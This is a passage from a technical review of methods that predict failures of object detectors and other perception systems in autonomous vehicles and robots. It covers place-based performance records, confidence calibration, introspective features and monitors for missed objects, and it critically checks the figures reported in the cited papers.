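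Scores measured against the laser can correlate well with true scores even when the record omits some of the objects the camera missed. For example, a camera detector might find six of the ten pedestrians at a crossing, while the laser finds five of those six and two of the four that the camera missed. The record then gains five successes, two misses and one false detection (the pedestrian whom only the camera found). The F1 score is 0.77 against the laser and 0.75 against the truth, although the record omits half of the missed pedestrians.

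This kind of shared miss is likely for small and distant people. *Hindsight is 20/20* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2022) notes that even the best scanners may register only a few tens of points on a small child some distance away. The child also covers few pixels in a camera image. A record built from laser labels is therefore weakest for some of the pedestrians that a camera detector is most likely to miss.

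### How often the vehicle decided wrongly

Gurău and colleagues tested two pedestrian detectors. One was a support vector machine that used simple colour and edge features, and the other was MS-CNN, a neural network among the best detectors of its time. They built the records for each trip from the other seven trips, so for most trips the records included later visits, which a vehicle in service would not have.

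They counted a denial as needless if the detector made no errors on the frame, and an offer as wrong if the detector made at least one. The table shows the results from 2017 at τ = 0.6. The middle three columns are percentages of all frames, and the last column can be calculated from them.

| Detector and costs | Matching | Needless denials | Wrong offers | Autonomy offered | Offered frames with an error |
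|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, equal | LOC | 51.4% | 1.4% | 6.6% | 21% |
| SVM, equal | APP | 27.7% | 12.4% | 41.3% | 30% |
| MS-CNN, equal | LOC | 39.7% | 6.9% | 16.6% | 41% |
| MS-CNN, equal | APP | 30.7% | 14.1% | 32.7% | 43% |
| SVM, threefold | LOC | 55.0% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 24% |
| SVM, threefold | APP | 38.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 26% |
| MS-CNN, threefold | LOC | 44.7% | 2.5% | 7.2% | 35% |
| MS-CNN, threefold | APP | 38.6% | 7.4% | 18.2% | 41% |

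(The paper prints 6.57% instead of 2.2% for the SVM with LOC at threefold cost. That repeats the value for equal costs and does not fit the rest of its row, so it is probably a misprint.)

The figures also imply that the SVM made at least one error on 43.4% of frames and MS-CNN on 50.6%. MS-CNN's higher rate is odd because it is the better detector. Gurău and colleagues suspect that it found pedestrians the laser had missed, which then counted as false detections.

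The records lowered the error rates of both detectors. The SVM erred on 30% of the frames that APP accepted, compared with 43.4% of all frames. The improvement was smaller for MS-CNN, from 50.6% to 43%, so a vehicle using MS-CNN would still make a detection error on about two frames in five, even if it drove itself only where its record was good.

The table only partly supports Gurău and colleagues' conclusion that always offering autonomy and always denying it both lead to considerably more mistakes than their methods. With the SVM and equal costs, always offering would have been wrong on 43.4% of frames, compared with 40.0% for APP and 52.8% for LOC. The results depend heavily on the choice of τ. In the 2016 experiment, with τ = 0.5, APP was wrong on 33.2% of frames, compared with 48.4% for always denying and 51.6% for always offering.

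With a threefold penalty for a wrong offer, offers break even only if the detector makes no errors on at least 75% of the accepted frames, by the same rule as in the risk-averse metric. LOC with the SVM reached 76%, barely better than a vehicle that never drives itself, and the other three combinations fell below 75%.

### Comparing LOC and APP at the same level of autonomy

It is also hard to tell from the table which matching method is better, because APP offered autonomy far more often than LOC and so had more chances to be wrong. Gurău and colleagues had dealt with this in 2016 by adjusting τ until both methods offered autonomy on roughly the same share of the route. The results are for the SVM with equal costs.

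| Autonomy offered | LOC, needless denials | APP, needless denials | LOC, wrong offers | APP, wrong offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.88% | 21.73% | 12.99% | 12.57% |
| 50% | 19.13% | 17.28% | 18.39% | 15.94% |
| 70% | 4.6% | 4.2% | 33.07% | 29.37% |

APP made fewer mistakes of both kinds at every level. When the vehicle drove itself for half of the route, wrong offers fell from 18.39% of all frames to 15.94%. Among the frames on which it drove itself, the share with a detection error fell from about 39% to 34%.

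The levels in the first column are approximate. The error figures imply that at the nominal 30%, LOC offered autonomy on about 36% of frames and APP on 39%, and that at 70%, LOC offered it on about 77% and APP on 74%. At 50% the two differ by less than a point, so that row is the fairest comparison. The 2017 paper reprints these results unchanged. Its other figures for the SVM imply a different overall error rate, so the two tables probably come from different runs.

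Appearance mattered less for MS-CNN than for the SVM. Gurău and colleagues suggest that a larger network already handles changes in lighting and weather better. If so, a modern detector may gain even less from APP, and the simpler LOC may be enough. They did not compare either method with the detector's own confidence scores, which they regard as answering a slightly different question.

### Success rates for objects and for frames

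The weak results may be partly due to how the method defines failure. The record estimates the chance that a single observation is correct, but the evaluation tests whether a whole frame is free of errors. If each observation at a location has an independent 80% chance of being correct, a frame with one pedestrian has an 80% chance of being free of errors, while a frame with four has only a 41% chance. The record is the same in both cases, so the vehicle will offer autonomy too readily in crowded places.

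Empty places have the opposite problem, because correct results there add nothing to the record. When no pedestrians are present and the detector reports none, the evaluation counts the frame as a success, but the counts do not change because there is no true positive, false detection or miss to record. A quiet lane that the car has passed a hundred times without meeting anyone can still have a failure probability of 0.6, the same as a place it has never seen. At τ = 0.6, the vehicle will still not drive there unless LOC's radius includes observations from busier places nearby.

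If an engineer counted every error-free frame as a success, the quiet lane would build up an excellent record even though the detector had never had to find a pedestrian there. The score would reflect how few false detections the lane produces, but the engineer couldn't use it to predict whether the detector would spot a child who ran out.

### One record for two kinds of error

Misses and false detections also count equally. A location with eight false detections and two misses has the same record as one with two false detections and eight misses, although the second is much more dangerous for pedestrians. A system could easily keep separate records of the share of pedestrians found and the share of detections that were correct. Gurău and colleagues suggest that future work predict the two kinds of error separately, so that the vehicle could, for example, lower its detection threshold where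 misses are likely.

Place records probably predict false detections better than misses. The team's examples include a bicycle rack, which the detector reported as a pedestrian every time, and a pole. These objects will still be there on the next visit, but a pedestrian the detector missed last week will be gone. A miss is therefore informative only if its cause is part of the place, such as a dark tunnel or a hedge that hides people at a bend.

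### Repeated observations and outdated ones

The Beta update assumes that observations at a location are independent once θ is known. The car took a picture about every 86 centimetres, so the same pedestrian usually appears in several frames. Suppose that four people waited at a crossing and each appeared in four frames, and that the detector found three of them every time and missed the fourth every time. The record then has twelve successes in sixteen, which gives a probability of failing of 0.126, but counting each person once gives three successes in four and a probability of 0.337. If wrong offers are weighted three times as heavily as wrong denials, this changes the decision from "deny" to "offer".

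Counting each person once per visit would remove most of this overconfidence, and the tracking filter on the laser detections could identify which detections are of the same person. Observations from the same trip would still share its weather and traffic, so 70,000 images from eight trips provide far less evidence than 70,000 independent images would.

The counts also never expire. Suppose a location has four successes in sixteen observations because of the bicycle rack, and the city then removes the rack. At τ = 0.6 and equal costs, the detector needs 15 successes in a row before the vehicle will drive itself there again. Giving old observations less weight would speed this up but reduce the effective sample size.

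Replacing the detector makes the whole record obsolete, but an operator who has stored the camera images and laser detections can rebuild the counts without driving the route again.

### Decisions that change every metre

In one test with MS-CNN, the decision to offer or deny autonomy changed after an average of one metre. The longest stretch of correct predictions was 55 metres, and the longest of incorrect ones was 30 metres. A car travelling at 10 metres per second would hand over control ten times a second on average, but a driver can need up to 15 seconds to take over. Gurău and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work.

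The records can still be useful without instant handovers. An operator could combine them over longer stretches of road to decide before the trip where a human should drive, or whether to take a different route. Longer stretches also include more observations, but averaging may hide a single bad spot, such as a crossing in deep shade, on an otherwise easy road.

### Fitting a detector to each place

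If a detector mistakes the same bicycle rack for a pedestrian on every trip, an engineer might prefer to train it not to. In *What Makes a Place?*, Hawke, Bewley and Posner (2017) trained separate pedestrian detectors for small sections of a route. They drove two laps of a one-kilometre loop in Oxford and labelled every pedestrian. For each frame of one lap, they trained a simple detector on the nearest frames. On the other lap, they used the car's estimated position to select the detector for the closest frame.

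To train each detector, they ran it on the local images, added its false detections to the training data as examples of background, and repeated this until it stopped improving. The pedestrian examples came from a standard dataset, so the only thing the detector learned about the place was what the background looked like.

| Detector | Average precision | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same simple design, generic training | 0.483 | 0.485 |
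| MS-CNN, generic training | 0.588 | 0.371 |
| Fitted to 1 frame | 0.622 | 0.354 |
| Fitted to 10 frames | 0.689 | 0.292 |
| Fitted to 100 frames | 0.689 | 0.288 |
| Fitted to 1,000 frames | 0.450 | 0.564 |
| Fitted to a full lap | 0.305 | 0.712 |

The miss rate is an average over several permitted levels of false detections. It fell along with the gain in precision, because a detector that no longer reports the local background can accept weaker evidence of a pedestrian. The local detectors beat MS-CNN even though they could process 20 frames a second and MS-CNN managed about two. (MS-CNN had learned from a different dataset, so the comparison is not entirely fair.)

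The best size for a "place" was 10 to 100 frames, or roughly 2 to 20 metres of road. With 1,000 frames per place, the simple detector could no longer separate pedestrians from all the backgrounds. Hawke and colleagues conclude that local training helps mainly because it compensates for the detector's limited capacity. A large modern network should learn many more backgrounds at once, so it would probably gain less from local training.

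The second lap came immediately after the first, in the same light and mostly the same surroundings, and Hawke and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for this kind of detector. They warn that if the scene changes substantially, a local detector will probably make false detections on the new background. It would still need a failure predictor, perhaps more urgently than a generic detector would.

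Hindsight (You et al.) uses past trips to improve detectors that work with laser scans. It stores a summary of what earlier scans showed at each location and adds it to the current scan. A distant shape that was also there on previous trips is more likely to be a bush than a person. On one of the two driving datasets, average precision for pedestrians roughly doubled for all four detectors tested, from 0.17 to 0.44 in one case. For pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away, who are the hardest to find, the same detector's average precision rose from 0.02 to 0.17.

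Hindsight needs labels for training but not for the past trips, and You et al. tested it on roads outside the training data. It therefore works in any area that a car has already scanned a few times. Unlike a performance record, it directly reduces the number of missed objects, but it does not estimate how likely the detector is to fail.

### Predicting performance in new places

A performance record cannot predict failures on a road the vehicle has never driven. Researchers met this limitation early in work on localisation, the task of working out where a robot is. In teach and repeat, a person drives a robot along a route once, and the robot then follows it by comparing its camera images with the stored ones. This works only while the robot stays close enough to the original path. In *Know Your Limits*, Churchill, Tong and colleagues (2015) added a model of expected localisation performance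 to the map so that a planner could account for it.

Dequaire, Tong and colleagues (2016) point out in *Off the Beaten Track* that such a model is tied to one route because it uses position as an input. They used the appearance of the scene instead. In one area, they trained a Gaussian process, which predicts a value together with its uncertainty, to estimate how far a robot could stray from its path before it got lost. The Gaussian process then made predictions for similar-looking routes far away, where the robot had not yet made any repeat runs.

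APP also uses appearance, but it cannot do this because it only searches for similar images near the vehicle's current position. An engineer could remove that restriction so that the vehicle also used records from similar streets elsewhere. The method would then resemble ALERT, which predicts failure from the image alone, and would lose information specific to one place, such as a particular bicycle rack.

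In *Compensating for Context by Learning Local Models of Perception Performance*, Hu and Kantor (2018) trained a small predictor on data that a robot collected at its own site. The predictor uses the appearance of new images from that site to estimate how well the perception system will perform on them. Hu and Kantor tested this on visual odometry, in which a robot estimates its own movement from camera images.

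In *Adapting to Context in Robot State Estimation*, Hu (2018) describes a robot with one camera facing the floor and another facing the ceiling. The robot recorded 30 minutes with each camera in each of five environments, some of which had dark carpets or bare ceilings that caused failures. Hu used 20 minutes of each recording to train failure predictors and 10 to test them. The median area under the ROC curve was about 0.85 for the floor camera, and the best predictors reached about 0.96 for the ceiling camera. Training one predictor on all five environments instead of one made little difference.

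The test data always came from environments that were also in the training data, so these results show that a robot can learn a site quickly, but not that it can predict failures at a new one. The labels came from the odometry system's statistical estimate of its error, without any outside sensor. Hu acknowledges that this estimate has trouble with systematic errors. If the system is always wrong in the same way, its errors may not show up in the labels, much like a pedestrian whom both camera and laser miss.

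### Learned warnings against counts of past failures

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* argues more broadly against statistics tied to locations. A robot must pass through every corridor several times to estimate the failure rate in each, and it has to fail in a corridor to learn that the corridor is dangerous. What it learns also doesn't carry over to a new building.

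The team's alternative, CPIP, builds on the depth-error predictor described in the section on video. Another network learns which of these errors lead to a navigation failure, such as a collision with a wall with no visible texture. Because both were trained elsewhere, CPIP can warn the robot in a new building before any failure has happened there.

CPIP still remembers places. Its map consists of locations and the paths between them, and each path has a travel time and a probability of failure. A failure or a warning raises the probability for that path, and the planner then looks for the route with the lowest expected cost. In terms of log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the update is

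new log odds = old log odds + log odds of the latest estimate − prior log odds.

If the prior probability of failure is 1% and the network estimates 50% from the first image, the probability for the path rises to 50%. A 50% estimate from a second image raises it to 99%. If both images show the same wall, the second adds little new information, so CPIP can become overconfident for the same reason as the Beta update.

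The team compared CPIP with a planner that counts past failures on each path. All the tests were in environments new to the robot.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with failure counts | Completed with CPIP | Catastrophic failures avoided with failure counts | Catastrophic failures avoided with CPIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a maze | 11 | 73% | 100% | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Robot on one floor of a building | 20 | 80% | 100% | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
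| Simulated car | 100 | 83% | 97% | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

A catastrophic failure is one from which the robot cannot recover even with human help, such as a collision. In the simulation, the planner with failure counts also had 11 non-catastrophic failures, and CPIP had 2. The numbers are small, especially in the maze, but CPIP did better in every comparison.

The tests favor CPIP because they use a new environment, where counts are least useful. The counts improve as the robot completes more tasks in the same building, so CPIP's advantage should shrink. The team also trained an ordinary network to predict failures directly from whole images. It did about as well as CPIP in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one, which fits this view.

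The argument about harmful failures also applies less to performance records for detectors. In Milton Keynes, a person could drive while the detector ran in the background, so a missed pedestrian added a failure to the record without endangering anyone. An operator can collect such records before the vehicle drives itself. The vehicle must still visit each place repeatedly, but this is a modest requirement for a bus or a delivery robot with a fixed route.

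## Judging a detector from its own outputs and internal features

Most recent failure predictors use the detector's own outputs or internal features, unlike ALERT, which uses only the image, and methods that rely on a performance record, which require earlier visits to a place.

### Calibrated confidence

A detector's scores are calibrated if about 80% of the boxes with a score near 0.8 are correct, and the same holds for every other score. To check this, an engineer groups the boxes from labelled images by score and compares each group's average score with its share of correct boxes.

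Calibrated scores let an operator estimate precision without labels, because the average score should match the share of correct boxes. In the street scene at the start of this report, the eight boxes have an average score of 0.78 and a precision of 0.75. But the scores don't indicate that the detector missed four objects.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that scores separate good boxes from bad ones. If the detector had given all eight boxes a score of 0.75, its scores would have been perfectly calibrated on that scene but useless for finding the two false detections. In *MetaDetect*, Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann (2020) similarly object that most recalibration methods correct scores on average but not for individual boxes.

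Under distribution shift, a detector's scores can be wrong even on average. Suppose 800 of 1,000 boxes with scores near 0.8 are correct in clear weather, but only 600 of 1,000 are correct in fog. The scores are the same in both conditions, so the operator can't tell from them that accuracy has dropped. Rahman and colleagues note in their survey that networks often make confident errors on data that differ from their training data.

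The survey also describes a method by Corbière and colleagues that trains a second network to predict the probability a classifier gives to the correct class. A classifier's usual confidence is the probability of the class it chose, which can be high even when the choice is wrong. If a classifier gives "car" 0.9 and "van" 0.1 for an image of a van, the usual confidence is 0.9, but the second network's target is 0.1. The second network's score predicted failures better than the usual confidence, but the network also has to learn from labelled examples, and a shift can affect it too.

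### Introspective capacity

In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2016) studied which kinds of classifier are uncertain when they should be. They defined introspective capacity as the ability to assign appropriate confidence to any test case, including one unlike anything in the training data. An introspective classifier is confident when it is right and highly uncertain whenever it is wrong.

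This matters most when a single error can do serious harm. A designer can make a robot more cautious by raising the penalty for hitting a pedestrian, but this helps little if the classifier assigns a real pedestrian a probability of one in a million.

The team trained seven classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries. All seven were perfect on 400 new images of these signs. The team then showed them five other kinds of road sign, for which neither answer was right, and measured their uncertainty by normalised entropy. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, this is

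−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 for complete certainty and 1 for an even split.

LogitBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had an average uncertainty of at most 0.06 on every unfamiliar sign. That corresponds to a probability of more than 99% for one of two wrong answers. Three classifiers based on Gaussian processes had average uncertainties between 0.54 and 0.93, which correspond to roughly 88% and 65%. Ordinary test scores had not shown this difference.

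Grimmett and colleagues attribute the difference in the classifiers' confidence to how they learn. LogitBoost and support vector machines each learn a single boundary between the classes. A Gaussian process averages over all the boundaries that fit the training data, weighted by how plausible they are. These boundaries give similar predictions near the training examples but diverge further away, so the averaged prediction there moves towards an even split between the classes.

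Using a classifier's uncertainty to spot unfamiliar objects works only if those objects end up far from the training examples, which Grimmett and colleagues admit nobody can guarantee. Among the unfamiliar signs, their classifiers were most confident about a speed-limit sign, probably because it resembles the lorry sign in the training data. High uncertainty alone doesn't make a classifier useful either. A random forest was uncertain about nearly everything, and on a pedestrian benchmark it found only 60% of the pedestrians, compared with 87% for the Gaussian processes.

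All seven classifiers predate deep learning. A modern detector is usually a single trained network, so in this respect it is closer to LogitBoost than to a Gaussian process.

### Predicting the quality of each box

Detectors usually produce many overlapping candidate boxes for one object. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and discards others of the same class that overlap it too much. The discarded boxes are useful evidence because a tight cluster of candidates is more likely than a lone box to mark a real object.

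For each box that survives this step, MetaDetect calculates 46 measures and adds the detector's probability for each class. The measures include the number of discarded candidates, their overlap with the surviving box, the spread of their positions and scores, and the box's size. A model made of many small decision trees learns from labelled images to predict the box's intersection over union with the true box. A second model learns to predict whether this value will be at least 0.5.

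The table shows how well MetaDetect separated correct boxes from false detections, measured by the area under the ROC curve. The detectors reported only boxes with a score of at least 0.5.

| Detector | Dataset | Confidence score alone | MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | KITTI | 0.918 | 0.964 |
| YOLOv3 | PASCAL VOC | 0.877 | 0.931 |
| YOLOv3 | COCO | 0.806 | 0.898 |
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 0.893 | 0.909 |
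| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0.848 | 0.861 |

KITTI is a set of driving images from Karlsruhe in Germany. MetaDetect was better in every case, but it helped YOLOv3 far more than Faster R-CNN. Schubert and colleagues also ran YOLOv3 ten more times per image with some of its units randomly switched off. Adding the uncertainty measures from these runs made no significant difference, so MetaDetect did not need the extra computation.

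In its best result, MetaDetect explained 92% of the variation in intersection over union for Faster R-CNN on KITTI, but only when the detector kept every box with a score above one in a million. At a threshold of 0.1, the figure was 41%. A very low threshold lets in many bad boxes that are easy to recognise, which raises the percentage without improving predictions for the boxes an operator would use. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may also have overfitted to these images.

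MetaDetect was not tested under distribution shift. Its measures depend on how the detector's candidate boxes normally cluster, and fog or a new camera could change that clustering.

MetaDetect rates only the boxes a detector outputs, so it can't flag an object with no box. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) describes a partial remedy in which the detector's score threshold is lowered and a second model like MetaDetect's removes the false detections. This can recover an object whose boxes scored too low, but not one for which the detector proposed no box.

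### Predicting accuracy on a frame

A robot often needs a single judgement about the whole image. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub trained a predictor to recognise frames on which a detector's mean average precision is low. They ran Faster R-CNN on labelled frames it had not been trained on, calculated the mean average precision of each frame, and marked those below a threshold as failures. Their predictor uses the last layer of the detector's backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. It takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each feature over the image.

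The study compares this predictor with others on the same detector. Two of them replace the internal features with features from networks unrelated to the detector, one trained to recognise objects (ImageNet) and the other kinds of place (Places365). These two are modern versions of ALERT, since they need only the image at the time of use. The table gives ROC areas for the stronger of two detectors. BDD is a more varied set of driving images from the United States.

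| Evidence | KITTI only | BDD only | Trained on BDD, used on KITTI | Trained on KITTI, used on BDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of boxes | 0.110 | 0.363 | 0.447 | 0.497 |
| Average confidence | 0.358 | 0.665 | 0.566 | 0.710 |
| Image features, ImageNet | 0.831 | 0.734 | 0.483 | 0.578 |
| Image features, Places365 | 0.823 | 0.744 | 0.493 | 0.637 |
| Detector's internal features | 0.846 | 0.795 | 0.587 | 0.825 |

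Without shift, image features came close to internal features on KITTI and fell about five points short on BDD. In the last two columns, the detector and predictor were both tested on a dataset they had not seen. Image features then did no better than chance on KITTI, and internal features did only slightly better. On BDD, internal features did not get worse, while average confidence beat both sets of image features. With the weaker detector, however, Places365 features reached 0.837 on BDD, close to the internal features' 0.856, so image-only predictors do not always fail under shift.

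The box count in the first row has an area of only 0.110 because Rahman and colleagues treated a large number of boxes as a warning, expecting crowded frames to be harder. An alarm for frames with few boxes would have reached 0.89 on KITTI, above the learned predictor.

The target, each frame's mean average precision, probably explains this. If a frame contains one car and one pedestrian and the detector misses the pedestrian, the score can't exceed 0.5. If the frame contains ten of each, missing one pedestrian may lower the score by only 0.05. A threshold on this score therefore flags many nearly empty streets but can pass a crowded one where the detector missed a pedestrian.

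Rahman and colleagues also report that their predictor caught more failures after a shift, but this doesn't show that it ranked frames better. The predictor caught 81% of failures when the stronger detector moved from BDD to KITTI, but with an ROC area of 0.587, an alarm that catches that many would normally also flag at least 64% of the good frames.

### Predicting accuracy over ten frames

Mean average precision can jump from one frame to the next even when the scene barely changes. A companion paper, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020), therefore predicts it over a sliding window of ten frames. The network combines features from several layers of the detector's backbone and assigns each window to one of five bands, each 0.2 wide. A mean average precision below 0.4 counts as a failure.

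The experiment used three driving datasets: one to train the detector, one to train the monitor on the detector's results, and one to test both. With Faster R-CNN, the monitor chose the right band for 65% to 82% of windows. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 88% to 95% of failures across two detectors and four combinations of datasets. A predictor that used only the last layer caught 23% to 71%, and one that used the size, overlap and scores of the boxes caught 8% to 21%.

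These results under shift are much better than those in the single-frame study. One likely reason is that the monitor learned from errors the detector made on unfamiliar data, while the single-frame predictor learned only from errors on familiar data. An engineer can train a monitor the same way by labelling some images from a new setting and using them for the monitor instead of the detector.

The figures need checking before anyone relies on them. In one setting, the monitor caught 88% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% at a 6.4% rate. These results imply an ROC area of at least 0.90, but the paper gives 0.873. Five of the eight reported areas are similarly lower than the paper's other figures allow. The predictor based on box sizes and scores also has identical results for both detectors, but in a different order, so some numbers may be in the wrong table.

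A window also delays the warning. If the detector suddenly starts to fail, the first bad frame is only a tenth of the evidence.

### Pruning the activations

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2023), in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, suspected that raw activations, the numbers a layer outputs, contain misleading detail. They set the smallest activations to zero, a method borrowed from work on recognising unfamiliar images. If a layer outputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 2.0 and 1.5, zeroing the lowest 60% gives 0, 0, 0, 2.0 and 1.5. A second network then learns to predict from the pruned activations whether the frame's mean average precision is below 0.5.

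Pruning between 70% and 90% of the activations raised the ROC area on BDD in all five versions tested. The best version reached 0.810, compared with 0.779 for the raw activations. It missed 11% of the failures, compared with 24% for the raw activations, but two of the other four versions missed more than the raw activations did. The improvement in ranking is therefore more convincing than the reduction in missed failures. On KITTI, pruning again raised the ROC area, but every version missed more failures than the raw activations did.

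A detector can also get a low miss rate by raising an alarm almost all the time. One variant, which rescaled the remaining activations, missed only 1% of the failures on KITTI but had an ROC area of 0.46, worse than chance.

Yatbaz and colleagues also compare their predictor with Rahman and colleagues' single-frame predictor, which had a published ROC area of 0.795 on BDD and 0.846 on KITTI. Those values are for monitoring Faster R-CNN, whereas Yatbaz and colleagues monitored a different detector, FCOS, so the comparison is weak evidence of which predictor is better.

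Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (*Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, 2024) made a fairer comparison by implementing the earlier methods themselves and testing them with FCOS, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8. They report that the share of errors their method missed on BDD was 9 to 17 percentage points lower than for the earlier methods.

### Internal features against confidence

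How much internal features outperform confidence depends partly on how the confidence scores are used. Averaging all the scores in a frame, as Rahman and colleagues did, discards most of the information in them. *LFA* compares internal features with a model trained on the detector's scores, counting a frame as a failure if the detector missed at least one object. The table gives the ROC areas.

| Dataset and detector | Confidence scores | Last layer | Last layer, pruned | Four layers (LFA) |
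|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.772 | 0.842 |
| BDD, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.805 |
| BDD, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.699 | 0.716 |

On BDD, the larger and more varied dataset, confidence scores beat both last-layer methods, and LFA was only slightly better than the scores. An operator with varied driving conditions should try a model trained on the scores before building anything more complicated. Pruning made the last layer slightly worse in three of the four cases, so its earlier benefit may depend on the detector or on what counts as a failure.

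Using several layers helped in all four cases. LFA learns how much weight to give each layer, but averaging them equally reached 0.820 with Faster R-CNN on KITTI, more than half of LFA's gain over the last layer alone. The most useful layer also differed between datasets. Yatbaz (2024) likewise found in *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* that, for detectors that work with laser scans, earlier layers are better for detecting errors, although using them takes more computation.

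LFA's result for Faster R-CNN on BDD shows how hard these predictors are to use as alarms. At the chosen threshold, LFA missed only 3% of the failures, but its F1 score and ROC area imply that it flagged more than three quarters of all frames. They also imply that Faster R-CNN missed an object in more than half of the frames.

### Accuracy on a whole unlabelled dataset

Sometimes an operator needs to know only the detector's overall accuracy, not which images it will fail on. Before sending a fleet to a new city, for example, it may be enough to estimate that accuracy from unlabelled images recorded there.

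The simplest estimate of accuracy is the network's average confidence, which is too high if the network is overconfident. For classifiers, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence as an alternative in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Using labelled images from familiar conditions, the engineer finds the threshold at which the share of images whose confidence exceeds it equals the classifier's accuracy. The estimated accuracy on new images is the share whose confidence exceeds that same threshold.

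Suppose a classifier is right on eight of ten labelled images, with these confidences:

0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.55.

A threshold of 0.70 leaves eight images above it. The classifier's confidences on ten unlabelled images from the new city are:

0.98, 0.92, 0.88, 0.79, 0.73, 0.69, 0.66, 0.60, 0.52, 0.45.

Five are above 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. The average confidence falls much less than the estimated accuracy, from 83% on the labelled images to 72%. The estimate is correct when as many wrong answers are above the threshold as right answers are below it, because the two kinds of error cancel out, so the threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones.

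The method fails if this balance changes in the new data. If the classifier is wrong but very confident on images from the new city, most of them will stay above the threshold and the estimate will be too high.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of problem in general. Without assumptions about the shift, estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for that data. For example, a camera on a farm might grade fruit as ripe or unripe by its colour. On a new farm, all the fruit is green, so the classifier calls it unripe. Every answer is correct if the fruit is the old variety, but every answer may be wrong if it is a variety that stays green when ripe. The images and confidences are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two.

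Methods can still work well on the shifts that occur in practice, but testing this requires at least a few labels from the new setting, because a method that works on fog and snow may not work on a new kind of vehicle.

Estimating a detector's mean average precision is harder than estimating a classifier's accuracy, because mean average precision also depends on box positions and missed objects. In *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measure how stable the box positions are. They run the detector normally and then again with part of its internal features randomly set to zero. They match the boxes from the two runs and average their intersection over union across the dataset. If a box 100 pixels wide moves sideways by 5 pixels, its intersection over union is about 0.90. Box stability correlated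 positively with mean average precision across various test environments. An engineer can fit this relationship on labelled datasets and use it to estimate mean average precision on an unlabelled one.

*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, ICCV 2025) describes a method that doesn't need the second run. Like MetaDetect, the method uses the candidates that non-maximum suppression discards. It measures how closely these agree with the boxes that remain and how confident the overlapping candidates are. The team corrupted labelled images to varying degrees to learn how these measures relate to mean average precision.

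Neither measure reflects objects for which the detector produces no boxes or candidates. The fitted relationship can account for these missed objects only if they become more common whenever the remaining boxes become less stable or less consistent.

### Choosing between image-only and detector-based predictors

Rahman and colleagues compared internal features with image features directly, and internal features did better with both detectors and in all four dataset settings. The advantage was often small without shift, though, and neither kind of feature worked well when the detector moved from BDD to KITTI. Similarly, in ALERT's results, the base system's own confidence often did better than generic image features.

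An image-only predictor can warn before the detector runs, but this saves little time. In the ten-frame study, the detector took 28 milliseconds per frame and the monitor another 3. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers about 31 centimetres in those 31 milliseconds. Skipping the detector saves computation, which may matter on a small drone, but not for a car that needs its detector on every frame. An image-only predictor with its own large network may even need more computation than a monitor that reuses features the detector has already computed. LFA adds 1.8 million parameters and takes less than a millisecond.

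Access to the detector may determine which methods an operator can use. An operator who bought a finished detector may receive only its final boxes and scores, which rules out methods that need internal features or the discarded candidates. The operator can still train a model on the scores or train an image-only predictor on the detector's errors.

Replacing the base system usually means retraining its failure predictor, but average thresholded confidence needs only a new threshold.

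## Why missed objects are hard to flag, and what can find them

A detector's scores, discarded candidates and internal features all help predict its errors. They help much more with false detections than with missed objects, because a missed object has no box for a predictor to examine.

Suppose a detector reports eight boxes whose calibrated scores add up to 6.8. About 6.8 of the boxes should be correct, so the expected precision is 6.8 / 8, or 0.85. If the detector missed m objects, its recall is roughly

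6.8 / (6.8 + m).

Recall is 1 if the detector missed nothing and 0.5 if it missed as many objects as it found (6.8, averaged over many such images). The eight boxes and their scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two.

An operator can learn a little more from candidates below the confidence threshold. If 200 of them each have a calibrated score of 0.01, and no two are on the same object, about two should be real. This estimates how many objects the threshold removed, but it doesn't show which of the 200 boxes contain them, and it leaves out every object that has no candidate. It also requires good calibration at very low scores, which engineers have little reason to check.

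A detector can even be more confident on scans where it misses objects. In their study of TRIM, the monitor for laser scans, Yatbaz and colleagues also tested a rule that flags a scan if its highest detection score is low. The rule had an ROC area of 0.436 for identifying scans with missed road users, which is worse than chance. They suggest that scans with missed objects tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest score.

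### Why a difficulty score is not enough

A high difficulty score means a detector would probably miss an object if one were there. Suppose that in thick fog a detector has a 40% chance of missing each pedestrian, independently of the others. The chance of at least one miss is 78% on a street with three pedestrians and zero on an empty street, although the fog and the difficulty may be the same.

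For this reason, *Failing to Learn* argues that ALERT, the drone predictor and performance records "cannot be directly used to flag missed objects". They can help an operator decide where to be careful, but a car that has to brake must detect that something is in front of it.

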